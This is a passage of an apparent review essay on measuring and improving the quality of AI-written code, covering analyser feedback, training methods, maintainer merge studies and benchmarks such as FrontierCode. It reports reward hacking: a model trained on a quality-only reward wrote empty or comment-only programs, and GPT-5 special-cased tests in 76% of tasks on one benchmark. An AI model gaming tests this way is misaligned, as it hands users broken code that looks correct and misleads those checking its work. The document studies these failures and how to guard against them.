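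Repairs that satisfy an analyser can also fail in less obvious ways. *Frustrated with Code Quality Issues?* (2023) introduces CORE, a tool that sends a model the warnings from the analyser CodeQL and keeps the revisions that no longer trigger them. This left 2,397 revisions for 453 Python files, of which 15 developers rejected 1,321 (55%). This probably overstates the number of bad repairs, because the developers were told to reject a revision when in doubt, and only one developer labelled each revision.

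CORE then uses a second model to grade the revisions. The developers rejected 48% of the revisions with the top grade and 83% of those from files where the second model accepted no revisions. The second model is therefore a useful but weak filter. About 71% of the files had at least one revision that a developer accepted, so the main difficulty was choosing the right one.

Some warnings can be fixed without a language model. Sorald, for example, fixes SonarQube warnings in Java using a handwritten template for each rule. In a comparison on 483 files and ten rules, Sorald cleared every warning in 378 files and CORE in 371, though CORE left fewer warnings overall (270 against 371). For rules that always have the same remedy, a template is also more predictable than a model, which may rewrite the whole function.

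### Training for quality

Giving a model feedback on each program requires extra calls. The alternative is to train the model to write cleaner code on its first attempt, either by improving the code it learns from or by rewarding it for clean programs.

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Code, Better Models*, ran SonarQube on 450,000 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of open-source code used to train language models, and found more than 200,000 code smells. They had a language model rewrite the functions to remove the smells, then trained DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen-Coder further on the cleaned code. The smells in the code these two models wrote fell by 80% and 83%.

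About two thirds of the smells in the original collection were names that broke the naming rules, and the share was nearly three quarters in code from three other models that Xue and colleagues examined. Teaching a model to name things differently could therefore account for most of the drop. SonarQube also guided the cleaning and measured the outcome, as it partly did for analyser feedback in Kadam's experiment.

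On 50 projects that had tests, the cleaning removed 97% of the code smells but preserved correct behaviour in only 91% of cases. That rate of new bugs would be unacceptable to a team cleaning its own code. These bugs may do less harm in training data, but the model then learns from some functions that no longer do what their descriptions say.

Xue and colleagues also surveyed ten experienced developers, who accepted 83% of the clean examples as they were and wanted to rework 77% of those with a code smell. But each developer had first read a description of the smell, which probably made them more critical of it.

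Rewarding clean programs relies on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes many programs, each gets a score, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, first based the reward only on the absence of problems, and the model learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments.

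They then combined two rewards. The quality reward is 1 if the analyser finds nothing and 0 otherwise, and the correctness reward is the share of unit tests that the program passes. The combined reward is

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × correctness

where α sets the weight of quality, and a program that does not run gets −1. The table compares the quality-only reward (α = 1) with an equal weighting (α = 0.5).

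| Program | Quality only | Equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes all tests, no warnings | 1 | 1 |
| Passes all tests, one warning | 0 | 0.5 |
| Runs but does nothing, no warnings | 1 | 0.5 |
| Passes half the tests, one warning | 0 | 0.25 |

The quality-only reward gives a function that does nothing the same score as a perfect one, which is much harder to write. With equal weights on correctness and quality, a perfect program scores higher, which gives an incentive to solve the task. But a program that does nothing still scores the same as a correct program with one warning, and higher than one that passes half its tests. On tasks that a model can rarely solve, the reward may therefore still favor an empty function. Giving correctness more weight would reduce this incentive.

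Yao and colleagues report that their method beat the alternatives they tested on a joint measure of correctness and quality. They judged quality with the same analysis tools that supplied the reward, so the result does not show whether people would find the code easier to maintain.

Kadam's experiment adds other measures. Kadam trained the two Gemma models in three ways, and the table gives the results for the larger one, Gemma 4 31B. All rows except the first show results with four calls, and the trained models also used best-of-4.

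| Technique | Warnings per thousand lines | LLM judge (1–5) | HumanEval+ | New contests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single attempt | 26.52 | 3.74 | 96.06 | 27.68 |
| Best-of-4 | 19.23 | 4.48 | 94.01 | 29.13 |
| Analyser feedback | 10.19 | 3.94 | 86.12 | 28.48 |
| Training on programs that passed tests and had no findings | 16.73 | 4.54 | 87.38 | 27.27 |
| Training on pairs of passing programs, preferring fewer findings | 15.08 | 4.51 | 85.47 | 28.02 |
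| Reinforcement learning with tests and analysers | 12.93 | 4.51 | 88.34 | 28.11 |

Reinforcement learning removed a third of the warnings that best-of-4 left, and the judge's score stayed about the same. This is better than analyser feedback, which produced code that the judge scored far below best-of-4, but again only the warning count improved. All three forms of training also lowered pass@1 on HumanEval+ by 8 to 11 points compared with a single attempt, and again there was no such loss on the new contests.

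A model can still manipulate a reward that includes tests, because it can also learn to special-case them. Kadam cites a benchmark designed to detect this, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks. Such a program passes its tests, and if it also has no warnings, it would earn the maximum reward.

The final check has to use tests that played no part in the training or the repair. The quality measure should also be independent. If the model learned from an analyser, for example, people could rate the code instead. For a single repair, the simplest precaution is to rerun every test that the old program passed and keep the old program if the new one fails any of them.

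## Judging changes to real software projects

Most of the programs described so far are standalone functions. Professional programmers spend much of their time changing existing projects, where a change can have faults that can't occur in a LeetCode-style task. For example, a model might write `getMinDistance` when the project already has a function that measures the distance to the nearest match in a list. Both functions work and every test passes, but if somebody later decides that distances should wrap around the end of the list, they have to find and change both.

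A change can also ignore the project's conventions or modify files unrelated to the request. Open-source projects try to catch such faults through review. A contributor proposes a change, called a *pull request*, and a *maintainer*, one of the people in charge of the project, either merges it into the main version or asks for improvements. Getting a change merged is usually harder than passing the tests, because the maintainer also has to maintain the code afterward.

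### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study that applied this standard to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues. The study used fixes by agents running on five models, from a mid-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Four active maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 of these fixes, covering 95 issues, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written a fix.

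The maintainer either accepted each fix or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR made two choices that favoured the models. It removed leftover debugging files before the review, and it asked maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

Review is partly a matter of taste, so a merge rate means little without knowing how often the same people accept good work. METR therefore mixed in 47 of the human-written fixes that the projects had actually merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. METR treats this as the highest rate that a model could reasonably reach and divides each model's merge rate by it:

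adjusted merge rate = merge rate / 0.68

A model whose fixes the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

The five models made 475 attempts at the 95 issues, and 265 of them (56%) passed the tests. The adjusted merge rate was about 32%, on average 24 points lower than the pass rate. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass the tests, even after the adjustment, though these averages put the share at a little over 40%. Without the adjustment, the gap between the pass rate and the merge rate is 35 points.

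The 68% baseline comes from 47 human fixes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's error bars leave out. If the true rate were 55%, the gap would shrink to about 18 points, and at 81% it would grow to about 30. The maintainers may also have recognised some human fixes they had seen before, which would raise the baseline and make the models look worse than they are.

METR also counted every fix that failed the tests as one that a maintainer would reject. To check this, maintainers reviewed 31 such fixes for 27 issues and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid fix for only one issue. The audits of the benchmark's tests described earlier found overly strict tests much more often. With only 27 issues reviewed, the true share of issues with a wrongly rejected fix could be as high as 19%, but that would still close only about half of the 24-point gap.

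### Why they rejected the rest

The maintainers could choose from three main reasons for rejecting a fix: it did not resolve the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or did not follow the project's standards. Some of the gap therefore comes from functional errors that the tests should have caught but didn't.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting fixes varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also judged more of its test-passing fixes functionally wrong. Claude 4 Opus's fixes were hardly more mergeable than 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Opus's rejected fixes had only quality problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models of its time.

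The size of the gap is better established than its trend. The table shows METR's estimates from several versions of the analysis, with standard errors.

| Analysis | Average gap, in points | Growth of the gap per year, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main result | 24.2 ± 2.7 | 9.6 ± 5.5 |
| No adjustment for the human baseline | 34.9 ± 2.2 | 15.5 ± 4.6 |
| Only models that led the field on release | 20.6 ± 3.0 | 4.1 ± 12.1 |
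| Only scikit-learn | 18.3 ± 4.6 | −12.1 ± 10.0 |
| Only Sphinx | 23.3 ± 4.1 | 21.4 ± 7.6 |

The gap is large in every row. How much it grows depends on which models and projects the analysis includes, and in scikit-learn it seems to have narrowed. METR calls its evidence on the trend suggestive at best.

METR also warns against reading the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt each, while human contributors revise their work after reading the reviewer's comments. Better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The human fixes in the sample changed only about 17 lines on average, so the study provides little evidence about large changes. The newest model tested came out in 2025.

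### Grading like a maintainer

Asking maintainers to review every fix is slow and expensive. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, instead has maintainers write down in advance what they would check. As Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, explain, the first version had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers wrote them for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The graders combine several kinds of check:

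| What the graders check | How they check it |
| --- | --- |
| The change does what the task asks | Run hidden tests. For open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to details such as the function names in the change |
| It breaks nothing and meets the project's build and style rules | Run the project's own commands |
| The agent's new tests are meaningful | Run them on the old code, where they have to fail |
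| It changes only what it needs to | Set limits on the files and number of lines |
| It is readable and fits the project | Have a language model review it against the maintainer's written criteria |

Each criterion is either a *blocker*, which the maintainer would insist on before merging, or a non-blocker. A solution passes if it meets every blocker, and its score is then the weighted share of the rubric that it satisfies. Otherwise it scores zero. If six of ten solutions pass and those six average 0.9, the pass rate is 60% and the benchmark score is 54%.

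Blockers can concern design as well as behaviour. One task, from a C++ project, asks for a function `LOG_WARNING()` that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and for its use everywhere the project prints a warning. For a message of several lines, the maintainer requires the first version below. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second (both condensed here):

```cpp
// Required
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
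              << "second line\n";

// Claude Opus 4.8
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text, because `LOG_WARNING()` currently writes to `std::cerr`, the standard error stream. But if somebody later redirects warnings to a file, the second version will send only the first line there. The second version would pass a test that compares outputs, but FrontierCode gives it zero.

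Current scores come from Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (27 October 2026). Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. The tasks also have 43% more blockers, and more of the criteria test thoroughness, such as whether an agent notices that the bug described in the request also exists in neighbouring code. The table shows each model at its best reasoning-effort setting.

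| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

The best and worst of the eight models were 11 points apart on version 1.1 and are 28 points apart on version 2.0. The tasks became larger and the criteria stricter at the same time, so the scores do not show which change hurt the weaker models.

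Cognition has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the coding agent Devin and trained SWE-2, one of the models in the table. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) used version 1.1 to advertise the model as nearly equal to Claude Fable 5.1 at 64% lower cost. Cognition still published the version 2.0 results, in which SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth place among the eight models.

Outsiders can't inspect the tasks, however, because Cognition keeps them private to prevent contamination. Contamination is still a concern because the projects are public. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run scores zero if the agent looked up a source that contains the solution.

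Cognition's claims about accuracy are also imprecise. Lu and colleagues say in one place that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, meaning it accepts fewer wrong solutions. In another, they say it makes 81% fewer errors of both kinds than other leading benchmarks.

### Is the gap shrinking?

In Kadam's FrontierCode runs, described earlier, counting quality lowered current models' scores by only 1 to 8 points. Compared with METR's 24 points, this looks like rapid progress.

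But the two figures measure different things. Kadam's penalty is probably the difference between the benchmark's pass rate and its score. In an example from Cognition that fits this reading, Claude Sonnet 5 had a pass rate of 57.6% and a score of 53.8% on the full set of tasks, a difference of 3.8 points.

If so, the penalty applies only to solutions that already meet every blocker, and only for faults that a maintainer would have let through. The two-part `LOG_WARNING()` message adds no penalty, because that solution has already failed. METR's gap includes every reason a maintainer would reject a fix that passes the tests, including bugs. Comparing the two would require the share of FrontierCode solutions that pass all the tests of behaviour but miss another blocker, which the pass rate and the score do not show.

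The rest of the evidence is mixed. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks in June, and Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the revised version by October. Better models therefore meet a maintainer's written standard more often, but their scores on ordinary tests have risen too. Sun and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between older and newer models' fixes for issues that both had solved. Repeating METR's review with current agents would be the most informative next step.

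### Small projects with a design to preserve

*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests design skills separately, because a rejected fix does not show which ones a model lacks. It introduces 21 small C++ projects, each designed around one aspect of maintainability, such as reusing existing code or keeping parts of a program independent of each other. An agent receives an ordinary request that does not mention this aspect, and its change must pass hidden functional tests and a separate check of the code's structure.

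In one task, the agent extends an `add` function in three steps to handle whole numbers, then two kinds of decimal number, then very large whole numbers. Most systems wrote the first version below, but the structural check requires something like the second.

```cpp
// Written by 17 of 23 systems
int       add(int a, int b)             { return a + b; }
float     add(float a, float b)         { return a + b; }
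double    add(double a, double b)       { return a + b; }
long long add(long long a, long long b) { return a + b; }

// Passes the structural check
template <typename T>
T add(T a, T b) { return a + b; }
```

The template is a single definition that the compiler applies to any type of number, so supporting another type needs no new code. Both versions return the same sums and pass the functional tests.

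Another task asks for filters in the form `status=open, priority=3`. The project already has code that reads and validates filters, and a good solution passes the text to that code. A shortcut is to write a new reader with its own validation, which is the same fault as the second `getMinDistance`. None of the 23 systems passed this task.

The systems solved 36% of the tasks on average, and the best two, which used GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 12 of 21. The systems did worst at keeping the parts of a program independent, succeeding in 2 of 46 attempts, although only two tasks measured this.

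Of the 483 attempts, 175 succeeded and another 64 passed the functional tests but failed the structural check. So 27% of the changes that passed the tests had the structural fault that the task was designed to reveal. However, Zhu and colleagues' table of results by task lists only 32 such changes, which would give 15%. Tasks that invite a particular shortcut produce more of these faults than ordinary work would.

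The structural checks reflect Zhu and colleagues' opinions about good design. They tried each check on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses, which shows that the checks can tell apart the designs they had in mind, but not that other developers would agree with their judgments. For a function as short as `add`, many programmers would accept four one-line definitions instead of a template. The case for a template would be stronger if the function had twenty lines.

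Zhu and colleagues emphasise that the systems passed 54% of the tasks with one step but only 21% of those with several. Some of that drop is expected, because a task with several steps offers more chances to fail. If each step independently had a 54% chance of success, a system would complete two steps 29% of the time and three steps 16% of the time. The observed 21% lies between these figures, so it is not clear evidence that poor early choices make later steps harder.

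The test conditions also differed from everyday use. Eleven of the 23 systems were agents that could read the project, but even they couldn't compile or run anything. This probably explains some of the 9% of attempts that did not compile, since an agent would normally see the compiler's error and correct it. The agents solved 45% of the tasks, compared with 28% for models without tools for reading the project.

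### Extending the same code again and again

The `add` task is a small example of a more general worry, that an agent may keep building on its own poor design. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), as Kadam describes it, has agents repeatedly extend their own solutions and measures after each extension how *verbose* the code is (how much longer than necessary) and how far its structure has *eroded*. Both measures rose during most runs. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded as the code in 473 open-source Python projects.

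Asking for good quality in the prompt improved the agents' initial code but did not slow its decline in quality. Suppose, for example, that the instruction lowers verbosity by 20% at first and that each extension then raises it by 10%, with or without the instruction. After three extensions, the instructed agent's code is still 20% less verbose than the other agent's, but it is 0.8 × 1.1³ = 1.06 times as verbose as the other agent's code was at the start.

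In Kadam's comparison, code from stronger models eroded less. The 2.3 figure comes from comparing agents that worked alone with open-source projects that people had reviewed and tidied, so the difference should be smaller for a team that reviews its agents' work.

### Evidence from the field

Benchmarks leave out the developers who choose the tasks, correct the output and decide what to keep. Field studies include them, but this makes it harder to tell what the AI contributed.

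Researchers can be surest that a model wrote the code when they generate whole projects themselves. In *Beyond Functional Correctness* (not the study of the same name by Huang and colleagues), Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) used the AI code editor Cursor to build ten applications from detailed descriptions, with a person guiding the work feature by feature. The projects averaged about 17,000 lines and scored an average of 91% for functional correctness in manual checks.

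Two analysers still found many design problems, most often duplicated code, long or complex methods and breaches of good practice for the framework in use. CodeScene reported 1,305 issues. SonarQube reported 3,193 after Kashif and colleagues removed 1,612 false alarms by hand, about a third of its original findings. Many studies use SonarQube's counts without checking them, and so may overstate the number of problems. Only 133 issues appeared in both tools' results.

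The remaining SonarQube issues amount to about 19 per thousand lines of code. Cursor wrote the code, so these issues come from AI-assisted work. But the study has no human-built versions of the same ten applications, so it can't show that the issues are more common than usual.

One study in Kadam's review traced analyser warnings to AI-written commits (saved sets of changes) in thousands of GitHub projects. Most of the warnings were code smells, and a substantial share of them were still present in the latest versions of the projects.

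Linking a warning to a particular change is more precise than comparing whole projects. But a developer may have edited the model's code before committing it, and a commit with no sign of AI use may still contain AI-written code. Warnings may also persist either because maintainers overlooked them or because they judged them harmless. In both cases, persistence is evidence against AI-written code only if warnings in human commits disappear sooner.

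Kashif and colleagues cite a study in which agents' pull requests contained significantly more redundant code than people's, yet reviewers responded to the agents' pull requests in a more neutral or positive tone. Reviewers may therefore be missing the duplication, although a friendly comment does not rule out a request for changes. Kashif and colleagues also cite a study in which projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. People and agents do not take on the same tasks, so neither study can separate the effect of who wrote the code from the effect of the task.

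The company GitClear reports that copied and pasted code makes up a growing share of changed lines, while moved lines, a sign of restructuring, make up a shrinking share. This is consistent with the worry about duplication, but the trend alone doesn't show what caused it, and Kadam gives such industry reports less weight than research.

The strongest attempt to isolate the effect of AI is a study by He and colleagues of GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, summarised by Kadam and by Kashif and colleagues. It uses a method called *difference-in-differences*. If warnings rise from 100 to 150 in projects that adopted Cursor and from 100 to 120 in similar projects without it, the method attributes the extra 30 to Cursor. This is valid only if warnings would have risen equally in both groups without Cursor. That assumption would fail if teams adopted Cursor because they were about to add many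 features.

He and colleagues found a large increase in development speed that soon faded, and a substantial increase in analyser warnings and code complexity that lasted. The estimate covers whole projects, so it can't show which lines a model wrote. Some of the extra warnings may reflect the extra code written in the early months, which stays in the project after the speed gain has faded.

The result is compatible with the controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with an assistant than code written without one. That experiment covered one round of changes to one application, while the projects in the Cursor study kept growing. Code with more warnings is also not always harder to maintain, especially when the warnings concern conventions.
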